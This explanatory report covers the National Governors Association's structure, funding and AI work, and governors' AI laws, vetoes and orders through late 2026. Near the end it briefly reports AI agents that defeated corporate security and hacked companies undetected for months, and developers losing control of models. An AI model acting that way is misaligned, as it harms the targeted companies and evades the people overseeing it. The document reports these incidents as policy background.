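# The National Governors Association and state AI policy in the United States

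## What is the National Governors Association, and what power do governors have over AI?

The National Governors Association (NGA) is the bipartisan association of the governors of the 50 US states and five territories and commonwealths. Governors formed it after meeting President Theodore Roosevelt in 1908 to discuss conservation. It lobbies the federal government on issues where its members agree, and it advises governors' offices on how to design and run policy. Both kinds of work involve artificial intelligence (AI). States have passed many of the country's first AI laws, and governors sign or veto the bills. Since 2025, both Congress and the White House have looked for ways to override these state laws.

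The association's articles of incorporation keep the two major parties in balance. According to the NGA's *A Governor's Guide to NGA* (2013), the chair alternates between the parties every year, and the vice chair, who always comes from the other party, automatically becomes the next chair. A nine-member executive committee runs the association, with four members from the chair's party and five from the other.

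Spencer Cox of Utah, a Republican, chaired the association in 2023–24 and Jared Polis of Colorado, a Democrat, in 2024–25, according to the NGA's *Initiatives of NGA Chairs*. Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma, a Republican, followed Polis. Wes Moore of Maryland, a Democrat, succeeded Stitt on 1 August 2026, with Mike Braun of Indiana, a Republican, as vice chair and next in line. *NGA Announces New Executive Committee, Commemorates the Power of Service* (Peck, 2026) lists a committee that still fits the old formula, with four Democrats, including Moore, and five Republicans, including Braun. In November 2026, 19 governors-elect attended the association's forum for new governors, according to the NGA's *ICYMI* (2026), so a good part of the 2026 membership will leave office within months.

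### Two arms, and who pays for them

Governors opened a Washington office for state-federal relations in 1967. Its staff keep in touch with congressional leaders and administration officials and lobby for the governors' shared priorities, according to the NGA's *State/Federal Relations*. A separate arm, the NGA Center for Best Practices (NGA Center), does research and gives governors' staff practical help. It often runs policy academies, in which teams from selected states work on one problem with outside experts. The Center does not lobby, so a Center brief on how states buy AI software is advice to governors. Letters to Congress about AI come from the lobbying arm.

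The NGA and its Center are legally separate but share the same members and management. The Internal Revenue Service treats the NGA as an instrumentality of the states, so it pays no federal income tax, and treats the Center as a charity. The 2013 guide dates the Center to 1997, but the Center's tax return, *Form 990* (2026), gives 1974 as the year the corporation behind it was formed.

Together they took in $28.3 million in the year to June 2025, according to the NGA's *Consolidated Financial Statements and Supplementary Information* (2026). Corporate partnerships brought in $8.2 million. Federal grants and contracts brought in $4.6 million, all of it for the Center. Members' dues brought in almost the same amount, and most of the rest came from foundations and other donors. The association itself received $7.8 million of the partnership money, which made up well over half of its revenue.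 Dues made up about a third.

In 2013 the NGA described a different arrangement, in which state dues paid for lobbying and corporate sponsors supported the Center. Dues could still cover the lobbying, since government relations cost only $2.0 million in the 2025 accounts, but not the association's total costs.

The NGA's partners include most of the large American AI companies. *NGA Partners* lists Amazon and Microsoft in the platinum tier, OpenAI in gold, and Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA in silver, alongside the American Civil Liberties Union, hospital groups, drug makers and utilities. Partners get the chance to bring issues they care about to the attention of governors and their top aides. Companies that state AI laws regulate, or might regulate, therefore help fund the association and get some access to governors in return.

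Dues matter politically as well, because a governor can stop paying them. In July 2025 some Democratic governors considered doing so, arguing that the NGA was too quiet about President Donald Trump's treatment of the states. Fox News' *Gov. Wes Moore says Democratic governors' frustrations with the NGA are 'justified'* reports that, according to a source, Laura Kelly of Kansas would stop paying the next month, and that Tim Walz of Minnesota was reportedly thinking of leaving. Both took part in the summer meeting a year later. The dispute suggests that the association can speak only on the narrow set of issues on which governors agree.

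### How the association takes a position

The NGA's 2013 guide sets out the process for adopting policy under Article IX of its articles of incorporation. A governor submits a proposal 45 days before a winter or summer meeting, and every governor receives the text at least 15 days before the meeting. A majority of the responsible committee must approve it, followed by two-thirds of the governors present at the closing session. A proposal that skips these steps needs three-fourths. Ordinary policy lapses after two years unless the governors renew it. Between meetings, a committee can adopt an interim position, which the governors review when they next meet. Because of the two-thirds requirement, a position generally needs votes from both parties.

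The National Governors Association (2025) set out its federal priorities for that year in a resolution dated 22 February. Three bipartisan task forces drew up the priorities and the executive committee approved them. The resolution then put them to the full membership and directed staff to promote them in Washington. The priorities do not mention AI by name. The closest item is "advancing technology innovation", which is listed on the same line as energy resilience.

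The association also publishes texts that fewer governors have approved. The executive committee has general authority over policy and can amend some standing policies alone. The chair and vice chair issue joint statements, as does the chief executive, Brandon Tatum, who is not a governor. In autumn 2026 the NGA also formed a council of governors on AI, whose recommendations of 22 November appear in the NGA's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026). Anyone citing "the governors" on AI has to check who adopted the text.

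None of these texts binds a state, because the NGA cannot make law. A governor who votes for an NGA position can later sign a bill that contradicts it. State legislators, who write the bills, are not NGA members.

State legislators have their own body, the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which also represents legislative staff. ASAE's *Working With State Organizations to Meet State Advocacy Goals* puts the number of legislators across all 50 states at 7,383. The Council of State Governments includes officials from all three branches, and its *Statement of Principles on Federalism* (2016) defends the states' role as "laboratories of democracy". The National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) represents the people who run the states' computer systems. The National Association of Attorneys General brings together the states' chief legal officers, whose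 duties include enforcing consumer protection law.

These groups do not always act together. NCSL, the Council of State Governments, NASCIO and two city organizations signed NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework*, a response to the president's AI order of December 2025. The NGA did not sign it.

### What a governor can do about AI

A governor's quickest tool is the executive order, a written directive to state agencies that doesn't need a vote of the legislature. Governors use these orders to manage the executive branch and to create commissions and study groups, according to the NGA's *Powers and Authority*. Gavin Newsom of California used one in September 2023 to make state agencies examine the risks of generative AI and write guidelines for buying it. An order can determine which chatbot a state agency may use, but a governor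 usually needs a statute to impose duties on a private AI developer.

All 50 state governors can veto a whole bill passed by the legislature, and some can also strike single items or send a bill back with changes. California Governor Newsom vetoed a bill on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, in 2024 and signed a narrower one in 2025. If a governor neither signs nor vetoes a bill, it becomes law after a set number of days in a large majority of states and dies in a smaller number.

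Much of the veto's value lies in the threat of it, because legislators who expect a veto have a reason to negotiate. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's frontier-model law in December 2025 only after legislators had agreed to amend it. This kind of influence can change what a law requires, but it doesn't appear in a count of signatures and vetoes.

Governors also draft the state budget, and agencies under them buy a great deal of software. Hochul used the 2024 budget to put state money into Empire AI, a computing center for New York's universities. That same year, Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania used state purchasing to test ChatGPT with state employees. A purchasing condition can influence vendors without regulating them, since only companies that want the contract have to meet its terms.

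Governors can also influence AI policy through appointments, though more slowly. In Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, the governor appoints the attorney general, who can take an AI company to court under consumer protection law. Elsewhere, the governor mostly has to work with an attorney general who holds the office independently. Voters elect the head of the education department in 14 states, and in 20 more a board or agency head fills the post without needing the governor's approval. In those 34 states, a governor who wants a single policy on AI in classrooms has to persuade an official the governor didn't appoint.

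The extent of these powers depends on the state. Legislatures can override vetoes, usually by a supermajority, and can refuse funding or reject nominees. They can also pass laws that override executive orders. In Arizona, the governor's orders hold only where no statute conflicts with them, according to a 2023 survey by the Council of State Governments. Courts can strike down an order that exceeds the governor's authority, or an AI law that violates the state or federal constitution, even if the governor and legislature both supported it. Federal law also limits what governors can do.

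### Preemption

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. It rests on the Constitution's supremacy clause, under which valid federal law prevails over state law. Congress can preempt state law explicitly, with a clause that forbids states to regulate a subject. Courts can also find preemption without such a clause when a company cannot obey both laws, when the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or when federal rules cover a field so fully that they leave no room for state rules.

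If a state requires AI developers to report serious accidents within three days and a federal act gives them thirty, the state rule probably still applies, since developers can comply with both by reporting within three days. But if the act also bars states from setting their own deadlines, the state rule no longer applies. Most of the argument over a national AI law is about clauses that bar state rules and how much those clauses should cover.

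A president's executive order cannot do the same thing. It directs federal agencies and cannot make law beyond the powers that the Constitution or Congress has given the president. An order can direct the Justice Department to challenge a state AI law in court, or direct an agency to write a rule under an existing statute. The state law stays in force unless a court blocks it for conflicting with the Constitution, an act of Congress or a rule that Congress authorized. The White House has also asked Congress to legislate, and the NGA's *In Summary* outlines the recommendations in its legislative framework on AI.

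A president can also try to influence states through federal grants, by ordering agencies to look for conditions they might attach. The National Governors Association, citing two Supreme Court cases on federal spending, argues that such conditions must appear in the statute, be unambiguous and relate to the program's purpose.

That argument comes from the NGA's Principles of Federalism, its standing policy on relations between the states and the federal government. The association adopted the principles in 1993 and has revised them nine times, most recently in September 2026. Stateline's *Governors and lawmakers say they're getting serious about states' rights* (2026) reported that Josh Stein of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Phil Scott of Vermont, a Republican, worked on the latest revision. John Dinan, a political scientist who advised them, told Stateline that both parties had used federalism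 opportunistically, depending on who held power nationally, but that he now saw strong agreement on strengthening the states.

The principles allow preemption but treat it as an exception. Under them, Congress should preempt state law only as far as a clearly stated national objective requires. When it does, it should accommodate earlier state action where possible, let states with stricter standards keep enforcing them, and also let states enforce the national standard. Applied to AI, this approach would make federal law a minimum standard that states could exceed. AI appears only once in the text, in a list of emerging areas of conflict that also includes elections, digital privacy and the National Guard. The principles allow preemption where "the national interest is at risk" but do not define the phrase, so two governors can both accept them and still disagree about a particular AI bill.

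The principles describe the law as slightly more favorable to the states than courts do. They state that only an act of Congress can preempt state law, but courts have held that agency rules authorized by Congress can too. The principles cite *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), in which the Supreme Court presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers unless it makes that purpose clear. However, in *Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016), the Court declined to use that presumption because the statute had an express preemption clause. A federal AI law written to stop state regulation would almost certainly include such a clause.

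If Congress did pass such a law, governors could not ignore it. According to the principles, states "lack authority to nullify federal laws", and governors should avoid suggesting otherwise. They could still criticize the law in public, challenge it in court, or decline to spend state money and staff time enforcing it.

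## What has the NGA done to help governors deal with AI?

The NGA has helped governors with AI mainly by holding meetings, briefing their staff and running advisory projects. In 2023 and 2024 this work introduced governors' offices to the technology. By 2026 most of it was about jobs, and the association had taken on outside partners, including a consulting firm and a nonprofit that AI companies help fund.

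### Early briefings and the 2024 winter meeting

The NGA was advising states on automation before chatbots became popular. SSTI's *NGA offers roadmap for state leaders to build a resilient workforce* (2020) describes a guide that the association researched for more than a year and finished before the pandemic.

In September 2023, the NGA Center held an introductory online event with the American Association for the Advancement of Science on how state agencies could use AI and what could go wrong, according to the NGA's *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence (AI) in State Government*. Another webinar covered ways to reduce the risks. The NGA's *State Resource List on AI* (2024) listed federal initiatives, Senate proposals and policy trackers for governors' offices.

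The Center also briefs governors' lawyers every month. The NGA's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for States Related to Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes between government's role in using AI to improve its own operations and its role in regulating how others use it.

Governors discussed AI at the NGA's winter meeting in February 2024, where Doug Burgum, then governor of North Dakota, led a discussion with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. According to the NGA's *Governors Discuss Artificial Intelligence Risks and Regulatory Priorities*, Andreessen said governments could regulate the technology itself, for example by deciding who may buy chips or download open-source software, or regulate how people use it. He urged governors to regulate uses, arguing that the law already forbids most of the harmful ones, such as using AI to plan a bank robbery or commit medical fraud.

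Burgum also worried about too much regulation, asking whether the country would "regulate ourselves in such a way that we have slower growth". Spencer Cox, who chaired the NGA at the time, and the governors of Montana, Tennessee, Virginia and Wyoming described what their states were doing. All six governors the NGA names were Republicans, so the session is weak evidence of what governors as a whole thought.

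Andreessen's argument works only where existing law covers the harm. Bill Lee of Tennessee, who took part in the session, proposed and signed a law that year to stop people from using AI to imitate artists' voices. That law regulates a use, as Andreessen preferred, but Tennessee still had to pass it. People also commonly argue for regulating frontier-model developers directly because a rule on uses can come too late when the harm is very large and only the developer could have prevented it.

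The NGA's 2024 commentary, *Governors Leading on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 20 states whose executive branches had acted on AI since August 2023, by executive order or in other ways. In Massachusetts, for example, Governor Maura Healey set up a task force to study AI's effects on the state, its employees, businesses and universities. In Rhode Island, Governor Dan McKee ordered a single structure for governing the state's data. The commentary doesn't recommend one approach over another or offer a model order, so it would mainly help a governor's aide find other states' orders to read.

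### The Working Group on AI and the Future of Work

In January 2026 the NGA Center launched its largest AI project so far, the Working Group on AI and the Future of Work. Its partners are the consulting firm McKinsey & Company and the Center for Civic Futures, a nonprofit that helps governments adopt AI. The members are governors' advisors from more than 20 states, according to the NGA's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). They meet every two months to compare what their states are doing and to hear from experts. An earlier version of the NGA's project page quotes governors of both parties on AI but does not list the members.

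The group's main task is to write a *Roadmap for Governors on AI & the Future of Work*. The NGA's *NGA Launches Working Group on AI & the Future of Work* set out four parts:

- a description of AI technologies and how they might affect work
- a survey of state and federal policy
- policy options and possible principles for governors
- ways for state governments to use AI in their own workforces

When the group met in March 2026, states described dashboards that track which occupations AI might affect, scholarships for quick retraining, and courses they design with employers, according to the NGA's *AI and the Future of Work Roundtable*. Some reported that local businesses couldn't explain what help they needed with AI. Others asked whether each state should build its own system for matching workers' skills to jobs or share a national one, and whether unemployment trust funds were the right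 way to support people who lose their jobs to AI.

McKinsey then presented research estimating that existing technology could in theory automate more than half of all US work hours. It concluded, however, that AI would change the tasks within almost every occupation without eliminating jobs en masse. That conclusion is a forecast and doesn't follow from the estimate. The two are compatible, though, since an employer may keep a person on a task that software could do, for reasons of cost, law or customer preference.

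Other forecasts are much worse. Boak (2026), in *One of the Democratic Party's brightest stars is co-founding a group*, reports a Boston Consulting Group estimate that the US could lose as many as 25 million jobs to AI within five years. If McKinsey is right, states should spend mostly on helping people learn new tasks in their current jobs. If losses come near 25 million, unemployment insurance becomes much more urgent.

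A panel at the NGA Center's workforce institute that same week was also more worried than McKinsey. The NGA's *Winter 2026 Workforce Development Policy Institute* summarizes the panel's view that entry-level jobs are already disappearing, with early signs of exposure among customer service workers, women with only a high school education and recent graduates. The panel advised states to act on these signs before official statistics confirm them. Acting early could mean paying for unnecessary programs, but waiting could delay help until people have been out of work for some time.

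The panel also gave advice on using AI inside state government. Maryland looks for the worst part of a frontline employee's job and uses AI to improve it within three to six months, which can win employees' trust sooner than a large reorganization. The panel warned that banning AI may make security worse because employees would use it secretly.

The NGA planned to publish the Roadmap in November 2026 but seems to have missed that date. As of 5 December, the NGA's *Workforce Development & Economic Policy* library listed the group's project page and its March meeting but no Roadmap. The delay may be short, since the partners had planned to unveil the document at a meeting in December. Governors' offices may already have received a copy privately. Without a public text, outsiders cannot assess the recommendations or the evidence for them.

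The Roadmap's timing matters because it was meant partly for new governors, more than 20 of whom take office in 2027. The March discussion suggests some likely recommendations. Participants wanted better coordination between employers and training providers, and apprenticeships that pair experienced workers with young colleagues who are comfortable with AI. They also wanted states to judge training by its effect on productivity. Many states now count the credentials people earn instead.

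### The RAISE US partnership

On 31 July 2026, at its summer meeting in Oklahoma City, the NGA announced a $1 million partnership with RAISE US, a nonprofit that prepares workers for an economy with more AI. Former governors Gina Raimondo, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Eric Holcomb, an Indiana Republican, had launched the nonprofit five weeks earlier. Raimondo said that Congress was unlikely to act boldly on AI and jobs in the next few years, and that states could test policies for Congress to adopt later.

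RAISE US aims to raise $1 billion over several years and had commitments for more than half of that at its launch, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). Its anchor partners are Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. Other backers include Bank of America, General Motors, IBM, Boston Consulting Group and several large foundations, Rockefeller among them.

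Neither the NGA's *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership to Promote States' Efforts* nor StateScoop's *Governors association partners on $1M AI workforce project* identifies who is paying for the $1 million partnership.

States will receive research from the partnership. The two organizations will look for ways to reward companies that retrain employees, to support people between jobs, and to tie training to jobs that employers need to fill. They plan to present their findings at the NGA's winter meeting on 18–20 February 2027. The announcement does not mention any grants to states.

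RAISE US gives more direct help to Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, which have their own agreements with it. In Arkansas it supports an AI-powered career service that connects students and jobseekers to training and employers. In Maryland it is helping to expand paid service programs for young people and to create an accelerator for displaced workers who want to start businesses. RAISE US also plans to test wage insurance, which replaces part of the income that people lose when they have to take a lower-paid job. These trials could produce much better evidence than a collection of promising examples if they include a comparison group.

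The funding creates a conflict of interest. Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026) points out that AI labs are paying to address harm to workers that their technology could cause. The Decoder's *The companies most likely to automate your job* questions the group's independence because its technology backers stand to gain the most from widespread use of AI.

As a safeguard, the RAISE US policy lab takes no corporate contributions. This rule may cover the joint research, since Cox described the lab as a resource for all states when the NGA announced the partnership. However, it isn't clear whether money from the OpenAI Foundation counts as corporate. The lab also belongs to an organization that depends on Amazon and Microsoft, so it has some reason to avoid recommendations they would strongly oppose, such as a tax on automation.

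On the same day, the NGA started another project with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. *New American Opportunity Project to Address Debt, AI-Driven Economic Disruption* (Peck, 2026) describes a plan to develop options on federal debt, the safety net and economic disruption from AI, and to promote them before the 2028 election cycle.

### Reliance on corporate partners

The NGA presents its work with companies as a strength. Timothy Blute, who runs the NGA Center, described its focus as "convening the right partners" in the NGA's *NGA Convenes Annual Policy Summit to Support Collaboration*. In *NGA Convenes Governors' Cybersecurity Advisors Annual Institute* (Beauregard, 2026), Brandon Tatum, the NGA's chief executive, argued that bringing governors' teams together with federal and industry partners lets states move faster and share what works. This view has some merit,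 because employers often know which jobs are changing well before the changes appear in a state's labor statistics.

But these partners also have interests in what states decide. At the March meeting, Chris Malachowsky, a co-founder of the chipmaker NVIDIA, urged advisors to treat AI as infrastructure, like water or electricity. He wanted states to invest in models, data centers and the energy to run them without expecting a quick return. NVIDIA would profit from that spending. At a second workforce institute in August 2026, an Amazon manager said that AI and automation "aren't replacing our workforce", and the NGA included the quote in its press release.

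McKinsey supplies research to the Working Group and free advice to RAISE US, so a mistake in its forecasts could affect both projects. It also sells companies and governments advice on adopting AI. Neither of the Working Group's two partners represents workers, although the president of the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, sits on the RAISE US advisory board.

No public evidence shows that a partner has changed the NGA Center's advice, and the March panel warned about entry-level jobs in a session that included the head of the Center for Civic Futures. The Roadmap could settle some of these doubts if it cites the source of each forecast and includes the less optimistic ones.

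### How a policy academy works

One of the NGA Center's current academies, the Policy Academy to Strengthen Benefits Systems through Innovative Technology, began in July 2026. It covers SNAP, the federal food assistance program, and Medicaid, which provides health insurance to people with low incomes. States run much of both programs. A July 2025 federal law introduced work requirements for Medicaid and changed those for SNAP. It also requires states to check people's eligibility more often.

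The Center began by inviting applications in May. The NGA's *Request for Applications* (2026) required a letter from the governor and a team of up to five people, including the governor's health or human services advisor, someone from the state's technology agency and the directors of the programs involved, or their delegates. Each team had to propose three to five goals it could make progress on within a year.

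The Center offered up to six places in the academy and chose American Samoa, Hawaii and Louisiana, according to the NGA's *NGA Welcomes Three States and Territories into Policy Academy*. Each team works with an outside expert, talks to NGA staff every month and joins a webinar with the other teams every two months. The schedule also includes in-person meetings at the start and end, and site visits if a team needs them. By July 2027, each team should have a plan ready to carry out and a short report on its progress. The Families and Workers Fund, a philanthropy, supports the project.

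The Center gave priority to academy applications with at least one technology goal, such as adopting AI, improving purchasing or using new sources of data. Teams can also get help judging software vendors, which may be useful for AI because agencies often buy it from outside companies. The request for applications doesn't mention grants, but a state that needs money to test an AI tool could apply elsewhere. For example, the Center for Civic Futures offered awards of $150,000 to $2 million for such projects, according to Route Fifty's *Nonprofit puts up $10M to help agencies test AI tools* (2026).

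Each team's definition of success depends on the goals it chooses. A tool that checks eligibility could help caseworkers approve people faster, or it could wrongly remove people who qualify. The NGA's first *Request for Applications* (2026), dated four days before the final version, listed preserving access to benefits as part of the academy's purpose. The final version dropped that phrase and put more emphasis on technology, though it still let teams set goals for access.

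### Cybersecurity, education, energy and criminal justice

The NGA's AI work on other subjects has mostly consisted of discussions. Beauregard reports that AI was on the agenda at the NGA's cybersecurity institute in August 2026, where advisors from more than 40 states and territories met with federal officials and companies.

The NGA's *Let's Get Ready to Implement a Roadmap for Governors* describes a conversation between Jared Polis of Colorado and the entrepreneur Mark Cuban about how AI might change learning. That roadmap is about education in general and is separate from the one on AI and work.

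Energy has received more attention because governors want to build power supplies faster. The *NGA Library* includes a project on reforming permits, and the policy summit in May 2026 had a session on balancing growth, cost and reliability. Both are relevant to data centers, which need a lot of electricity, but neither is specifically an AI program. In its 2024 commentary, the NGA mentions one criminal justice briefing, on using data and technology.

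### Has this work changed state policy?

It is hard to name a state that changed an AI order, law or program because of the NGA, and the NGA doesn't claim any such change in its accounts of its AI work. The earliest state action listed in the 2024 commentary dates from August 2023, a month before the NGA Center's introductory webinar. Maryland and Utah had agreements with RAISE US before the NGA did. In these cases the NGA seems to have spread ideas that some governors already had.

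The NGA mostly reports attendance at its events. Its 2026 workforce institutes drew people from 39 and 40 states and territories, and its May policy summit drew people from 17. These figures show that governors' offices find the events worth attending, but not what attendees did afterwards.

The NGA's work could affect state policy without leaving much evidence. A lawyer who hears about another state's order at a monthly briefing may borrow a paragraph from it without crediting the NGA. Staff may also drop a bad idea after talking to colleagues elsewhere, without anyone recording it. States also need fewer resources to use the NGA Center's work than to do the same research alone, so even a small benefit could justify the time they spend on it.

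Policy academies offer the best chance of finding an effect, because teams set goals in advance and report on them. The organization Third Sector praised what states can achieve with this method in an NGA release on an earlier academy, but it had helped run that academy, which was about job training for people on SNAP and had nothing to do with AI. The 2027 reports from American Samoa, Hawaii and Louisiana will be more useful if any of the three chose AI as a goal and measured error rates or waiting times before introducing it.

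## What have governors done about AI with their own powers?

Governors began with rules for their own agencies. When legislators started sending them bills on private-sector AI, many governors, including Democrats, vetoed, weakened or delayed the strictest ones. In September 2026 several Democratic governors became much more willing to regulate the most capable models. By then governors of both parties were also limiting data centers.

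### How state agencies use AI

The executive orders of 2023 to 2025 are mostly alike. The governor appoints a board of officials, lists principles such as privacy and fairness, and tells agencies to train employees, write purchasing rules and test a few uses.

Gavin Newsom's order of September 2023 led to staff training, workforce reports and pilot projects in California, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Wes Moore of Maryland signed a similar order in January 2024, creating an AI Subcabinet to write an action plan, Government Technology reported. His technology secretary said the measures needed no legislation, according to The Banner. That made them quick to adopt, but it meant legislators hadn't set aside money for them. One critic in Maryland Matters' *Moore announces focus on AI, updating state computer systems* liked the order's six principles but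 said things with timelines and budgets tend to move faster. By October 2026, Moore called parts of the order "antiquated now", according to ABC News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (2026).

Republicans issued similar orders. Glenn Youngkin, then governor of Virginia, set AI standards for state agencies in January 2024, and Spencer Cox of Utah ordered a "pro-human" approach to adopting AI, according to KSL's *Utah governor signs order for 'pro-human' AI integration into state government*. In early 2025 two Republicans, Youngkin and Greg Abbott of Texas, and a Democrat, Kathy Hochul of New York, banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from state devices.

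Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro signed an order in September 2023 creating a governing board for generative AI, and in January 2024 he announced a pilot of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations. About 175 employees from 14 agencies used it to draft text, do research, summarize documents and get help with computer problems. In March 2025 the state reported that they had saved an average of 95 minutes on each day they used it. More than 85% rated the experience positively.

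Ninety-five minutes is about a fifth of an eight-hour day, but the figure covers only the days on which people used ChatGPT. Someone who used it two days a week would have saved an average of 38 minutes per working day. The employees estimated the savings themselves, and people who enjoy a new tool may overestimate how much it helps. Nobody timed the same tasks with and without ChatGPT. The average also doesn't show what employees did with the time they saved, or whether their work got better or worse.

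The pilot is good evidence that employees found ChatGPT useful, but it doesn't reliably measure how much the state gained. A stronger test would give licenses to a random half of an office and compare how many applications each half processed and how many errors it made. Shapiro still offered AI tools to more state employees after the pilot, which may have been sensible because a license can pay for itself even if the actual savings are far smaller.

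### Frontier models in California and New York

Regulating private AI was harder for governors, because signing a bill could impose costs on companies that might move or invest elsewhere. The best-known case is California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down fully, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

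Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them. It could exempt a small model that helped run a power grid while regulating a large one used for harmless tasks. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security. Supporters replied that only the largest models were likely to cause the disasters the bill addressed, and that a high threshold spared startups.

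Newsom then convened a group of AI experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency from developers. SB 53, which he signed that September, built on the report. Under the law, large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't require outside audits or a way to shut models down.

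SB 53 also defines frontier models by computing power, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Newsom's objection to regulating by size therefore cannot fully explain his veto of SB 1047. The bigger difference is that SB 1047 would have let the state sue a developer for taking too little care, whereas SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose their precautions and follow them.

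New York's legislature passed its own frontier bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The original text barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill close to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. She kept a stricter 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

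Companies save money when two large states ask for nearly the same documents, but New York gave up the chance to find out whether a stricter law would work. Illinois has since gone further. According to *Gov. Pritzker creates AI Cabinet to assess risks, recommend safeguards* (Miller, 2026), J.B. Pritzker signed the AI Safety Measures Act in the summer of 2026, making Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of the largest developers.

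### Discrimination laws in Colorado, Virginia and Texas

Other bills dealt with the use of AI in ordinary decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Colorado passed the first broad law of this kind in 2024. It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, including unintentional discrimination. Businesses that used such systems would have had to assess their effects, tell people about the AI and let them appeal a decision.

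Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the country's first broad AI law in May 2024, but told legislators he had reservations about its complexity and its effect on the state's technology companies, and asked them to revise it before it took effect. They couldn't agree on how, so in August 2025 they moved the start from February to June 2026. Polis, who also supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, signed a weaker replacement in 2026. The new law doesn't require businesses that use AI to take preventive measures such as risk assessments, according to Colorado Newsline's *Polis tells Colorado lawmakers to go easy on tech regulations* (2026). That requirement was the best-known part of the original law, and it apparently never took effect.

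Polis argued that a "small to mid-sized state" cuts itself off from opportunity when it sets its own rules, though he was willing to copy rules from California, Texas or New York. His worry is reasonable for companies that could stop serving Colorado, but less convincing for employers and landlords in the state, who can't easily leave to avoid a rule on how they use software. And if every small state waited for a large one, the large states would in effect write the national rules.

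Youngkin vetoed a similar Virginia bill, HB 2094, in March 2025. He argued that it would burden startups and discourage investment, and that existing laws already dealt with discrimination and misuse of data. Those laws apply when a company discriminates with software, but a rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision, let alone have the data to prove bias. Assessments are meant to find such problems earlier, though companies whose systems are harmless also have to pay for them.

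Abbott took a middle course in Texas. An early draft resembled Colorado's law, but the act he signed in June 2025 mainly bans building or using AI with the intent to cause certain harms, including unlawful discrimination, self-harm and crime. If an employer's software rejects more women than men, that result alone doesn't prove a violation. The act took effect in January 2026, and only the attorney general can enforce it, after giving companies 60 days to fix a problem. It requires far less paperwork from companies than Colorado first planned, but it does little about unintentional bias.

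### Other measures

Governors found it easier to sign laws about a specific harm, as most of the cases below show.

| Governor | Measure | Date | Effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spencer Cox (R), Utah | AI Policy Act | March 2024 | Creates an office that can relax rules for companies testing AI; makes some businesses disclose their use of AI | In force since May 2024, with later changes |
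| Bill Lee (R), Tennessee | ELVIS Act | March 2024 | Protects people's voices from unauthorized AI imitation | In force since July 2024 |
| J.B. Pritzker (D), Illinois | HB 3773, on hiring | August 2024 | Bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate; requires notice to workers | In force since January 2026 |
| J.B. Pritzker (D), Illinois | HB 1806, on therapy | August 2025 | Bars companies from offering therapy by AI; lets therapists use AI for office work | In force since August 2025 |
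| Gavin Newsom (D), California | SB 243 | October 2025 | Makes companion chatbots follow a protocol for suicidal users and remind minors to take breaks | In force since January 2026 |
| Ned Lamont (D), Connecticut | SB 2 | 2024 and 2025 | Would have regulated high-risk AI; Lamont opposed it | Neither version became law |
| Kathy Hochul (D), New York | LOADinG Act | December 2024 | Requires disclosure of some automated systems in state government; protects state workers | In force, with changes made in 2025 |
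| Mike DeWine (R), Ohio | School rule in the state budget | June 2025 | Requires every public school district to adopt an AI policy | Districts' deadline passed in July 2026 |
| Ron DeSantis (R), Florida | AI bill of rights and data center limits | December 2025 | Proposed parental controls on chatbots and protection from higher power bills | Bill of rights failed in the regular 2026 session |

The Connecticut Senate passed SB 2 in both years, but House leaders expected Governor Lamont to veto it and did not call a vote.

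### The orders of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Newsom returned to ideas he had rejected two years earlier. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) also makes this connection. His order of 18 September cites AI agents that had defeated companies' security measures and hacked other companies, in some cases for months before anyone noticed. It also cites apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons, and calls from within the industry for slower development.

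The order gave state officials until 16 November to assess four possible changes to California law:

- placing independent evaluators inside large developers' labs
- having outsiders verify the safety documents that developers already file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and testing it regularly
- making developers report incidents in which they lose control of a model

The order also set 2027 deadlines for carrying out a law Newsom had signed that month, under which the state will certify organizations to check AI models. Outside audits and a shutdown mechanism were central to SB 1047, but the order addressed only whether they would work and imposed no requirements on developers.

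The resulting 85-page report went beyond the order's questions. It calls for mandatory safety standards, state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, and limits on the most alarming kinds of AI development, according to the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of supporters' reactions. One supporter, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, highlighted a proposed ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. He also noted that the report leaves legislators to decide who chooses and pays the evaluators. That decision could matter as much as the audits, since evaluators have a reason to be lenient if the developer can replace them.

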